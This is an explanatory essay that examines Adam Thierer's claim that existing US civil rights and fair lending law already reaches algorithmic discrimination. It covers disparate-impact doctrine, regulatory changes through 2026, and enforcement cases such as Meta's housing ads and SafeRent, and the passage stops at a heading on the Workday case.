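# Adam Thierer's argument that civil rights and fair lending law already cover algorithmic discrimination

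## What does Thierer claim?

Lenders, employers and landlords in the United States use software to screen applicants, and the software can disadvantage some groups. Adam Thierer argues that civil rights and fair lending law already covers this problem, so legislatures should rely on that law before they write new statutes for AI.

Suppose a Black woman applies to a bank for a mortgage, and scoring software that the bank bought from a vendor turns her down. The software also rejects Black applicants far more often than white ones. She or a regulator could invoke the statutes that forbid any lender to discriminate, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. Or a legislature could write a law specifically for AI, which might require the bank to test the software before using it.

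Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington that promotes free markets and limited government. His book *Permissionless Innovation* defends a general freedom to innovate, and his work on AI starts from the same principle.

Two federal statutes cover the mortgage. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and the Fair Housing Act (FHA) of 1968 bans it in housing and housing finance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements ECOA through Regulation B. The bank must also send the woman an adverse-action notice stating why it turned her down. If she had applied for a job, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 would cover her instead. It bans employment discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces it.

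Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination under these statutes. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Disparate impact, also called the effects test in lending, is liability for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if the harm is unintended. *When Machines Discriminate*, from The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, explains that even a practice with a sound business reason can be unlawful if there is a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity. Algorithmic discrimination is the broad term for unlawful or unjustified disadvantage to a protected group that results from an automated system's output.

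In AI bills, the vendor that built the scoring software is the developer, and the bank that uses it to make decisions about people is the deployer. An ex ante rule is a duty that applies before harm occurs, such as an impact assessment or pre-market approval. An ex post remedy is a lawsuit, penalty or order that follows an alleged harm. Thierer wants the law to rely mainly on ex post remedies.

### From a group paper to a bill in Texas

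An early version of the argument appears in *The Coming Onslaught of “Algorithmic Fairness” Regulations* by Chilson et al. (2022), which the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, released through its Regulatory Transparency Project. Chilson et al. write that if someone thinks an algorithm is biased, "many layers of anti-discrimination regulations" can already address it. It is a little hard to tell how much of this is Thierer's own view, because the publisher warns readers not to assume that any individual author holds the views in the paper. But Thierer's later footnotes credit the paper to Neil Chilson and himself, and at least seven of the paper's notes cite Thierer's own writing, so it can't be far from what he thinks.

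In April 2023, Thierer named the statutes in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence*, a study for R Street. Thierer (2023) writes that the Civil Rights Act, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act apply to algorithmic bias, that the Fair Credit Reporting Act and ECOA "could address" discrimination in credit, and that the FHA covers real estate. The discussion takes up three sentences on page 36, at the end of a list that includes consumer protection, product recalls, contract law and insurance. Its notes cite government pages about the statutes and a law review article on AI in employment. Thierer asserts there that the statutes apply, but he does not explain how the woman with the mortgage would prove her case.

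Thierer's model is the computer industry. He points out that the United States never had a Federal Computer Commission, and that firms released products freely while the law dealt with harms as they appeared. One of his examples of a remedy is from February 2023, when the federal road safety regulator required Tesla to update its driving software in more than 300,000 vehicles. A recall suits a defect that shows up on the road, but a skewed credit score is harder to notice because a rejected applicant cannot see how the software treated everyone else.

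Later that year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, was considering what role government should play in auditing AI. In *Comments of the R Street Institute on AI Accountability Policy*, Thierer told the NTIA to review existing government powers before pursuing audits or impact assessments. He counted more than 2.1 million federal civilian employees and over 430 federal departments, and listed the EEOC among the agencies already active on AI. He thought government should encourage audits but leave them voluntary.

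Thierer made this argument most bluntly in October 2024, when he attacked a draft Texas bill in the R Street Institute's *Texas Should Reject the European Path Toward AI Regulation*. He wrote that discrimination is "already flatly illegal" under Texas and federal statutes, and that plenty of existing remedies apply to anyone whose AI violates civil rights. He objected that the bill assumed algorithmic discrimination was everywhere and required developers and deployers to act in advance to prevent it. Texas lawmakers later narrowed the bill. Thierer thought it had improved, but in a comment reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*, he still called it excessive and said such issues were better handled at the federal level.

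### The argument as premises

Thierer never sets the argument out formally. Assembled from these texts, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anti-discrimination statutes apply whatever tool the decision-maker uses.
2. Agencies and courts can enforce them when the tool is an algorithm.
3. Ex ante rules cost more than the harm they prevent.
4. Legislatures should add new law only where somebody has shown a gap in the old.

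So a discrimination law written for AI should wait.

Thierer's strongest claim is that existing civil rights and fair lending law covers algorithmic discrimination. *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, which he gave to a House subcommittee in May 2025, cites two official documents in support. In the first, from 2023, the heads of four federal enforcement agencies affirmed their authority over automated systems. In the second, from 2024, the Massachusetts attorney general advised that the state's anti-discrimination law applies to AI as it would in any other context. Critics mostly accept that the law covers AI but dispute how much protection it gives. Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*, for instance, describes disparate-impact protection as a patchwork of federal statutes, many of which the courts have weakened.

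Those documents provide weaker support for the claim about enforcement. They show that officials believed they had authority, but not that anyone has used it to win a case over a biased algorithm, and Thierer describes no such case to the subcommittee. The headcount in the NTIA comment has the same weakness, since a large federal workforce may contain very few people who can examine a credit model.

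When Thierer objects to the cost of regulation, he usually criticises the idea of an "FDA for algorithms", a name some academics have taken from the title of an article by Andrew Tutt. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company may sell it, and an equivalent agency would do the same for software. Chilson et al. give two practical reasons against it. A machine learning system takes its behaviour from data, so certifying the algorithm alone would not show a regulator how the system performs in operation. Developers also release new versions weekly or even daily, so every improvement would have to wait for government certification. Thierer adds that paperwork burdens small firms most, and both the group paper and the NTIA comment quote official European estimates of compliance costs.

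These are decent reasons against licensing. They are weaker against a rule that requires the bank to test the finished software on its own applicants, because by then the data are available. Thierer also doesn't estimate how much discrimination ex ante rules might prevent, which he would seem to need in order to claim that their costs exceed their benefits. He opposes any requirement that AI systems be perfectly explainable because, he argues, nobody can fully explain a complex model. ECOA, one of the statutes he relies on, already requires lenders to give reasons in an adverse-action notice. Those reasons can be far less than a full account of the model, so the requirement is compatible with his position, but a lender that cannot explain its software has trouble complying with existing law too.

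Thierer wants lawmakers to wait until someone shows a gap in existing law, and the R Street Institute post on Texas comes closest to describing a procedure for this. In it, he praises a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts legislation for states. Under the bill, a state would inventory the uses of AI within its borders and identify "regulatory gaps where existing law is insufficient". He does not say what would count as a gap. For example, a lack of lawsuits over lending software might mean that the software is fair, or that applicants never learn they have a claim.

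### From waiting to a moratorium

In 2023 Thierer wrote in the R Street study that Congress "could tweak existing laws" if novel or persistent problems developed, and that some ex ante limits might eventually become necessary. In February 2024 he also conceded that agencies might need more resources or training to deal with algorithms, in a list of principles that he attached the next month to *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “White House Overreach on AI”*. He was discussing consumer protection, fraud and product recalls, so it is hard to read this as a call for more civil rights investigators.

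In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, a comment to a House working group, Thierer (2025) revived R Street's proposal from the year before for a time-limited halt on certain new AI rules at federal, state and local level. He asked Congress to consider including state "AI discrimination" laws, such as Colorado's, in the moratorium. Existing law, including civil rights statutes, would still apply to AI during the pause. He argued that the pause would give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and give policymakers time to find out which problems deserve regulation. He cited as precedents a 1998 act that kept states from imposing discriminatory taxes on internet commerce and a 2004 act that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight.

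This conclusion is much stronger than the premises support. If new law should wait for a demonstrated gap, a state that demonstrates one should be free to fill it. Under a moratorium, it could not do so with an AI-specific rule until the moratorium expired, however good its evidence. Thierer answers in the May 2025 testimony that states could still pass technology-neutral rules, provided these did not interfere with interstate algorithmic commerce. A state could presumably tighten its fair housing law for all landlords, but a good deal of screening software is sold across state lines, so this condition might leave states little room to act. The Tech Policy Press essay *Congress Is About to Hand Corporate America a License to Discriminate* objects that Washington was weakening its own oversight while preparing to preempt the states, which would leave people seeking jobs or loans without federal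 or state protection.

Congress dropped a ten-year moratorium from its budget bill in July 2025 (Goodwin, *With TRAIGA, Lone Star State Leans Into AI Governance Regulation*, 2025). In September, Thierer made a more specific proposal in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), suggesting that Congress either try the moratorium again or preempt particular kinds of state law. For discrimination, preemption would bar states from regulating AI development in advance through audits and impact assessments. He argued that any ex ante discrimination rule should be federal and use existing civil rights standards, while states would keep their power to punish harmful uses after the fact. He repeated that some federal agencies might need training or resources, this time for AI oversight in general.

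Thierer distinguishes between the development of AI, which he says belongs to Congress, and its use, where he says states have a role. This distinction doesn't match the laws he had been criticising. The Texas draft would have required deployers to carry out impact assessments, and a bank that assesses its lending software is assessing a use. If his aim is to block all duties that apply before any harm occurs, whether they fall on developers or deployers, the distinction doesn't describe that aim.

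In May 2026, Colorado replaced the law Thierer had attacked with one that applies existing state anti-discrimination law to automated decisions, according to DLA Piper's *A new AI law replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026). Thierer has continued to oppose AI-specific statutes. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (September 2026), which he wrote with Nicholas Thielman, attacks a federal bill to ban superintelligent AI.

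### Disparate impact and the executive order

When Thierer claims that discrimination is already illegal, he could mean both disparate impact and disparate treatment, or only the latter. Under disparate impact, the woman with the mortgage may have a case even though nobody at the bank or the vendor meant to harm her. To show disparate treatment, she would need evidence of intent, and a scoring model may provide none.

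Thierer does not say whether he means intentional discrimination or disparate impact. The Texas post, the April 2025 comment and the two 2025 testimonies all discuss discrimination or civil rights law without mentioning disparate impact. By contrast, Dean Ball, who also opposes the Texas draft bill, attacks it in Hyperdimensional's *California Hold My Beer* because it would hold companies liable for disparate impact with no evidence that anyone intended to discriminate.

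Thierer's writing doesn't settle whether the existing law he has in mind covers discriminatory effects or only intent. He insists that policy should judge algorithms by their outputs and outcomes and leave their design alone. Applied to lending, that sounds very like the effects test. But the 2022 group paper lists, among worrying regulatory moves, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into whether to ban "any system that produces discrimination", a phrase that describes effects. His argument is much weaker if the law he has in mind covers only intent.

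His position on enforcement raises a similar doubt. His argument relies on existing statutes, so it depends on agencies being willing to enforce them. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order on AI that included steps against algorithmic discrimination and pressed the FTC to police the AI market harder. Thierer objected to both in testimony in March 2024, saying that they opened the way to a new regulatory regime without express authority from Congress. That is consistent with wanting the old statutes enforced, and a note to the testimony recommends giving existing agencies, whose tools include civil rights laws, a chance to work. But he did not say where enforcing those statutes against an algorithm ends and a new regime begins. When he addressed Congress in May 2025 and cited the Biden-era agencies' joint statement, federal policy on disparate impact had already changed.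 That change might keep the EEOC from acting on AI bias, according to the headline of Law360's *Disparate Impact Shift May Prevent EEOC Action on AI Bias*.

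## How do existing laws reach an algorithm's decision, and where do critics see gaps?

Thierer is right that the federal civil rights and fair lending statutes ban discriminatory decisions whether or not the decision-maker uses software. As the National Law Review notes, Title VII applies to an AI hiring tool just as it does to any other selection procedure. Critics doubt whether someone like a mortgage applicant could prove that an algorithm discriminated against her.

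### Why intent is hard to show

A developer builds a scoring model by training it on records of past applicants until its predictions fit those records. If postcode or choice of college correlates with race in the records, the model can sort people by race even if nobody intended it to or wrote a rule about race.

Chiraag Bains, who wrote both the Brookings article and the report for The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, therefore expects disparate-treatment claims against AI systems to fail often. Most people who build these systems don't want them to discriminate. One of Bains's examples is a tool from the health company Optum that helped hospitals identify patients who needed extra care. The tool used past spending as a measure of illness. Black patients had cost less than equally sick white patients, probably because they had received worse care, so the tool underrated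 their needs even though Optum and the hospitals presumably wanted it to be accurate.

It is also unclear whose intent should count. A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, lists as candidates the people whose past decisions make up the training data, the developers who selected the data and tested the model, and the users. The chapter discusses this problem under the Constitution's equal protection clause, which restrains governments, but a court could face it under the statutes too. Deleting race from the data doesn't help much either. The chapter cites Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, who found that race correlates so strongly with other factors that withholding it from a sentencing algorithm won't prevent disparities and could make them worse.

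Some claims of intentional discrimination should still succeed, such as when a developer programs a system to sort people by a protected trait. Intent is less clear in cases like Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which was trained on ten years of applications and learned to mark down résumés that mentioned a women's college or a women's sports team. Bains thinks this would legally count as explicit classification by sex, and so as disparate treatment, even though Amazon did not expect it. The Harvard chapter analyses the same tool as a disparate-impact problem. It adds that, for constitutional purposes, inadvertent bias would not become intentional discrimination just because an employee noticed the pattern. If specialists classify such a well-known example differently, an ordinary applicant can hardly count on proving intent.

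### The steps of a disparate-impact claim

A disparate impact claim does not require proof of discriminatory intent. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with the jobs, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without discriminatory intent.

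Under Title VII, a plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Court held that cannery workers could not rely on workforce statistics alone and had to identify the hiring practice responsible. Software may make identifying the practice easier, since a screening tool is a specific practice and usually leaves a record of its decisions. Title VII also lets a plaintiff treat a whole decision process as one practice if she shows that its elements cannot be separated, so she may not need to examine how the model works.

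The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Under *Wards Cove*, the plaintiff had the burden of persuasion, but Congress moved it to the employer in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Congress did not define "job related" or "business necessity".

Even if the employer justifies a practice, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Bains imagines a warehouse that rejects anyone who cannot lift 50 pounds. The rule excludes more women than men, and the employer says that its staff move heavy boxes all day. A woman could answer that most of the packages weigh under 25 pounds, or that machines can lift them.

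### A hiring tool, worked through

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a tool selects 300 of the men and 180 of the women for interviews. The women's selection rate is 18% and the men's is 30%, a ratio of 0.60. Under the four-fifths benchmark, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to select 240 women to reach that benchmark. With this many applicants, chance is a poor explanation for the gap of 12 percentage points, which is about six times its standard error.

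The employer might say that the gap comes from the applicants, perhaps because fewer of the women had relevant experience. The plaintiff would reply that the tool determines how much weight experience gets. She would probably get past this step, since the same tool alone selected from all the applicants.

The employer would then produce a study showing that people with high scores do better in the job. The plaintiff should ask how the study measured performance. If it used managers' ratings, and the managers had rated men too generously, the tool may predict their ratings well but actual job performance much less well.

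Suppose the plaintiff's expert finds another model of similar accuracy that selects 28% of the men and 25% of the women. The ratio is 0.25 / 0.28 = 0.89, which is above the benchmark, and chance could easily produce the remaining gap. The plaintiff would argue that the employer should switch. The employer could reasonably answer that the new model may be slightly less accurate, and that it selects 530 people instead of 480, which would require 50 more interviews. The plaintiff could propose a higher cut-off score, but that might change the ratio again.

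In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, takes the strict view that the alternative must be equally effective, with cost taken into account. But when the Office quotes the statute on this point, it puts "equally effective" in square brackets because the words are its own addition. It relies on *Wards Cove* for the standard, but Congress provided in 1991 that the law on alternatives should be the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided that case. The Office could answer that *Wards Cove* drew on a 1988 opinion. Under the strict view, the plaintiff might lose because of those 50 interviews.

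The benchmark may not last much longer. It is only a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations, effective July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. The EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive part of the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

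No final rule seems to have followed by early December 2026, so the benchmark apparently remains in effect, though the administration has disowned it. Repealing it would not end the plaintiff's case. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that disparate-impact liability will remain even if the guidelines are repealed, and a court could still consider the 0.60.

### How firm the law is in each field

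Disparate impact has its strongest legal basis in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991 and no agency can repeal a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel instead reads the provision narrowly, as a way to catch practices that probably conceal intentional discrimination. Its opinion is not a court ruling, so judges can reject it. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders called the opinion a risk to employers, presumably because an employer that relied on it could still lose in court.

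In housing, the doctrine rests on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held five to four that plaintiffs can bring disparate-impact claims under the FHA. The Court also limited these claims. A statistical disparity is not enough by itself, and defendants must have room to explain the valid interest behind a policy. Justice Anthony Kennedy, one of the five, has since retired, and Bains warns in the Brookings article that a more conservative Court could overturn the decision. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation, but repeal would not change the Court's reading of the statute.

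ECOA provides the weakest basis for an effects test. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended one, citing the legislative history. The CFPB removed that statement, effective July 2026. It argues, in a passage quoted in Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, that ECOA lacks the "effects-based language" found in other statutes. Title VII, for example, covers practices that "adversely affect" a person's status as an employee.

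The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, disagrees. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* argues that Congress modelled ECOA on *Griggs*, and that the statute's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait supports disparate-impact claims. The CFPB's reading is plausible from the text alone, since that phrase could easily refer only to a lender's reasons. NCLC's better argument is that regulators and courts read the statute as allowing disparate-impact claims for some 50 years, and Congress amended it several times without objecting. Judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so they are free to reject either the CFPB's new position or its old one.

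The woman with the mortgage can avoid this dispute by suing under the FHA. If she had applied for a car loan, she would have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong about ECOA, or else rely on state law. NCLC finds credit discrimination statutes in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them clearly cover unintended effects.

### A predictive score as its own defence

Even where disparate impact applies, a model's accuracy may protect the firm that uses it. A model finds whatever predicts the outcome its developer chose, and an employer can present that prediction as the business necessity. Scholars cited in the Harvard chapter worry that this would allow proxy discrimination, which is discrimination through traits that stand in for race or sex. According to the chapter, once everybody uses AI, a plaintiff may also struggle to show that a system without AI would serve the employer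 as well.

The reply is that prediction alone doesn't satisfy the statute, because the practice must be related to the job. Optum's tool, for example, could have predicted spending perfectly and still misjudged who was ill. The alternative can be another AI model, as in the hiring example. The Harvard chapter itself says Amazon would have had a weak defence if it had used its résumé tool knowing about the bias, since it could obviously have adjusted the tool.

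That reply works if courts demand real evidence of job-relatedness. It mostly fails under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, which requires only that a practice be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid purpose. The Office presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job-related, and would impose liability only for arbitrary ones. Very few commercial models are arbitrary, so an employer could win at this step with little more than a plausible account of what its tool predicts, and the plaintiff would have to find an alternative.

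### Correcting a disparity may itself be discrimination

An employer that discovers the 0.60 ratio may also worry about being sued for fixing it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would be liable. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact law conflicts with the Constitution, but Justice Antonin Scalia predicted that it would eventually have to.

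The Office of Legal Counsel thinks the conflict is real. It argues that disparate impact pressures employers to make decisions based on race, and that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It notes that a federal appeals court has extended *Ricci*'s reasoning to sex, so the employer in the example would have the same worry about replacing its model.

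*Ricci* partly answers this question. New Haven threw out the results of an exam that people had already taken. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to make it fair to every group. Choosing the 0.89 model before applications open looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results. Adding points to women's scores would be different, because the 1991 act bars employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. The Harvard chapter argues that courts should read *Ricci* narrowly, so that firms can correct both human and automated systems that are neutral only in form.

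The Office's position is hard to apply. It says that an employer who refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller disparity gives grounds for inferring intentional discrimination. But if the employer adopts that alternative to reduce a racial disparity, the Office's account of neutral changes seems to make that intentional discrimination too. Until the Supreme Court gives employers a lawful way to respond to a bad test result, a cautious company may prefer not to test its software at all, which is a poor outcome for a policy that relies on existing law.

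### Sectors and firms outside the statutes

Whether discrimination is already illegal, as Thierer claims, also depends on where it happens. Bains points out that no freestanding federal ban on disparate impact covers health care, education, criminal justice or the sale of goods and services. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers organisations that receive federal money, as many hospitals and schools do. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue under it over disparate impact, which left enforcement to the government. The Justice Department dropped its disparate-impact rules under Title VI in December 2025, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did the same in July 2026. Even before those changes, a patient whose needs Optum's tool had underestimated would have had trouble finding a federal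 claim.

Title VII applies to employers, employment agencies, unions and training programmes, and a software vendor is not obviously any of these. According to the Harvard chapter, at least one federal court has held that a vendor can be liable for a hiring decision as the employer's agent. That theory may not cover a developer that sells a model but has no part in the decisions.

Thierer could answer that most of these gaps have nothing to do with AI. If a hospital clerk had ranked patients by past spending, the effect and the law would have been the same. The Harvard chapter cites a similar argument from the 1990s, when Judge Frank Easterbrook said that cyberspace didn't need its own body of law any more than horses had. On this view, a legislature that dislikes the gap in health care should ban unjustified disparate impact in health care, whether a person or an algorithm causes it. Bains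 would rather have Congress pass a disparate-impact law for AI. Thierer's answer would be a fair argument about how to draft the law, but by making it he would concede that a gap exists.

### Applicants who never find out

All of these claims require a plaintiff who suspects that something went wrong. Credit law gives her some help by requiring an adverse-action notice. Under ECOA and Regulation B, a lender that turns her down must give specific and accurate principal reasons or tell her how to obtain them. The lender cannot simply say that she failed to reach a qualifying score.

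The CFPB applied this duty to AI in two circulars, which are policy statements for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) advised that the duty applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender cannot defend itself by saying its model is too opaque to understand. A lender that uses a separate method to approximate the reasons for the model's decisions must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

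The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that a lender may not choose the closest reason from the checklist on the bureau's sample forms if it isn't the true one. For example, if a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, citing "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal has limited practical effect because the circulars created no new duties and mostly quoted the statute and Regulation B. NCLC confirms that the 2026 rule did not change the section on adverse-action notices. A lender with an unexplainable model is therefore still at risk, but it no longer has a regulator's written warning that opacity is no excuse.

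The notice also has limits that better guidance could not fix. It tells the woman which factors counted against her, but the lender does not have to explain how or why they did. Even an accurate notice may not show her how the software treated white applicants, a comparison she needs for a disparate-impact claim.

Job applicants have less right to an explanation. American employers generally don't have to explain an adverse decision to an employee, according to the Harvard chapter. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers, landlords and insurers to give notice of an adverse decision only when they act on information in a consumer report, such as a background check from an outside company. The act doesn't entitle an applicant to notice if the employer's own software rejects her based on her résumé.

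A defender of existing law can correctly reply that human recruiters don't explain themselves either, but a single recruiter's prejudice affects fewer people than software that thousands of employers use. The defender can add that agencies can investigate without waiting for a complaint, though this helps only if they choose to do so.

The adverse-action notice also fits poorly with Thierer's preference for remedies after the fact. Lenders must be ready to give reasons whether or not anyone has proved discrimination, and the 2022 circular cites court decisions that describe this duty as a way to prevent discrimination. Congress added the duty to ECOA in 1976, so the body of law Thierer wants to rely on has contained a preventive rule for half a century.

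## What has enforcement achieved, and what remains of it?

In April 2023 the heads of the CFPB, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the EEOC and the FTC promised to enforce existing law against automated systems. Chopra, Clarke and colleagues wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that their legal authorities apply to such systems "just as they apply to other practices". Thierer later cited the statement to Congress, but it has no legal force, as stated in a note at the end. All four officials have since left those posts.

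Actual cases are better evidence, and there are few of them.

| Case | Who brought it | Law and theory | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Meta | Justice Department | FHA; disparate treatment and disparate impact | Machine learning | $115,054 penalty and a new ad system (2022) |
| EEOC v. iTutorGroup | EEOC | Age Discrimination in Employment Act; disparate treatment | Fixed rule | $365,000 (2023) |
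| Louis v. SafeRent | Two tenants and a non-profit | FHA and Massachusetts law; disparate impact | Statistical score | $2.275 million (2024) |
| Earnest settlement | Massachusetts attorney general | Consumer protection and fair lending law; mainly disparate impact | Underwriting model and a fixed rule | $2.5 million (2025) |
| Mobley v. Workday | Job applicants | Title VII, age and disability law, California law; disparate impact | Machine learning | Undecided |

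No court has decided whether any of these systems broke the law. Four of the cases settled, and the Workday case has not reached trial.

### Meta's housing ads

Meta used machine learning to choose which Facebook users saw a housing ad. The Justice Department alleged that the software relied partly on traits such as race and sex. It said this was disparate treatment because Meta had deliberately classified users by those traits, and disparate impact because the results differed between groups. A lender that keeps race out of its model would be much less exposed to a disparate treatment claim.

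The housing department filed its complaint in August 2018, according to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement*. Nearly four years later, in June 2022, the Justice Department sued Meta and announced a settlement the same day. The penalty of $115,054 was the most the FHA allowed. Meta's revenue that year was about $117 billion, which is roughly the amount of the penalty every half-minute.

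The rest of the settlement mattered more. Meta stopped using a tool that found housing-ad audiences by looking for people who resembled a group the advertiser had chosen. It also built a Variance Reduction System, which compares the users who were eligible to see an ad with those who saw it. Suppose women receive 50% of all ad impressions among the eligible users but 62% of the impressions for one housing ad. The variance is half the sum of the gaps for women and men:

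½ × (|0.50 − 0.62| + |0.50 − 0.38|) = 0.12, or 12%.

The system then adjusts the advertiser's bids to bring the two groups closer. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance for sex at or below 10% on 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions. For race, which Meta estimates from surnames and postcodes, the target was 81.0% of those ads. In January 2023 the Justice Department said court oversight would run until June 27, 2026.

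Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by running pairs of identical ads, one with it and one without. The system reduced variance but raised the cost per person reached. The researchers also criticised the targets for requiring Meta to balance impressions rather than people. Meta could comply by showing an ad repeatedly to the same few users, or by showing it less to the favoured group without showing it to anyone new. An alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group at lower cost, so the trade-off between variance and reach came from Meta's design.

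Existing law did change a machine-learning system in this case, though imperfectly. It required measurement, numerical targets and an outside reviewer, which are the sort of duties Thierer dislikes when a legislature imposes them in advance. He could reply that these duties fell on one company after a specific allegation. Meta also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which is some evidence that a single case can change conduct beyond its own subject.

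### Three smaller settlements

*EEOC Settles Its First Discrimination Lawsuit Involving Artificial Intelligence Hiring Software* (2023), by the law firm Duane Morris, overstates the iTutorGroup case in its title. The company hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC (2023) alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. Because somebody had to write that fixed rule, the EEOC could allege intent, and the case is little evidence about software that learns a bias from data.

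An applicant who was immediately rejected exposed the rule when she reapplied about a day later with a more recent birth date and got an interview, HR Dive reports. This test works well when one input decides the result. If a model inferred age from an applicant's graduation year and work history, changing the birth date might make no difference.

The company denied the allegations. More than 200 applicants were due to share the money, an average of less than $1,825 each. The rejections dated from early 2020. By the time of the settlement in August 2023, iTutorGroup had stopped hiring American tutors.

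The SafeRent case involved a harder problem. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent. According to her complaint, a management company rejected her because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening firm, and told her it could not override the result. The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2023) describes a score from 200 to 800 based on credit history, evictions and other factors, weighted by how well they predict the outcome of a tenancy. It is unclear whether machine learning set the weights. The score did not account for vouchers, even though a housing agency pays part of the rent directly to the landlord.

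The plaintiffs argued that this reliance on credit history hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. Median credit scores were 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. According to Fortune (2024), SafeRent replied that it only supplied a score and that landlords made the decisions. Judge Angel Kelley rejected that defence in July 2023. She held that the FHA applies to SafeRent even though it is not a landlord, according to a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein (*Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*).

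This is good evidence for Thierer's claim about coverage, since a 1968 statute applied to a modern software vendor without amendment. It doesn't show that the score was discriminatory, because at that stage a judge must assume the facts in the complaint are true and decide only whether they would support a claim.

SafeRent settled without admitting liability, and the court approved the deal in November 2024, two and a half years after the lawsuit began. For the next five years, SafeRent customers who want a score must certify that the applicant does not hold a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) limits both groups of claimants to voucher holders who were denied housing in Massachusetts, so a Black applicant with a low score but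 no voucher got no money.

The closest case to that of the woman with the mortgage is the one against Earnest, a student lender. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a settlement over Earnest's underwriting. The state alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that Earnest had not tested its models for unfair disparities. A separate fixed rule rejected applicants based on immigration status. The state used existing law against a lender's algorithm, as Thierer says it can. Because Earnest settled, no judge decided whether a college's default rate is a justified input.

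### Workday

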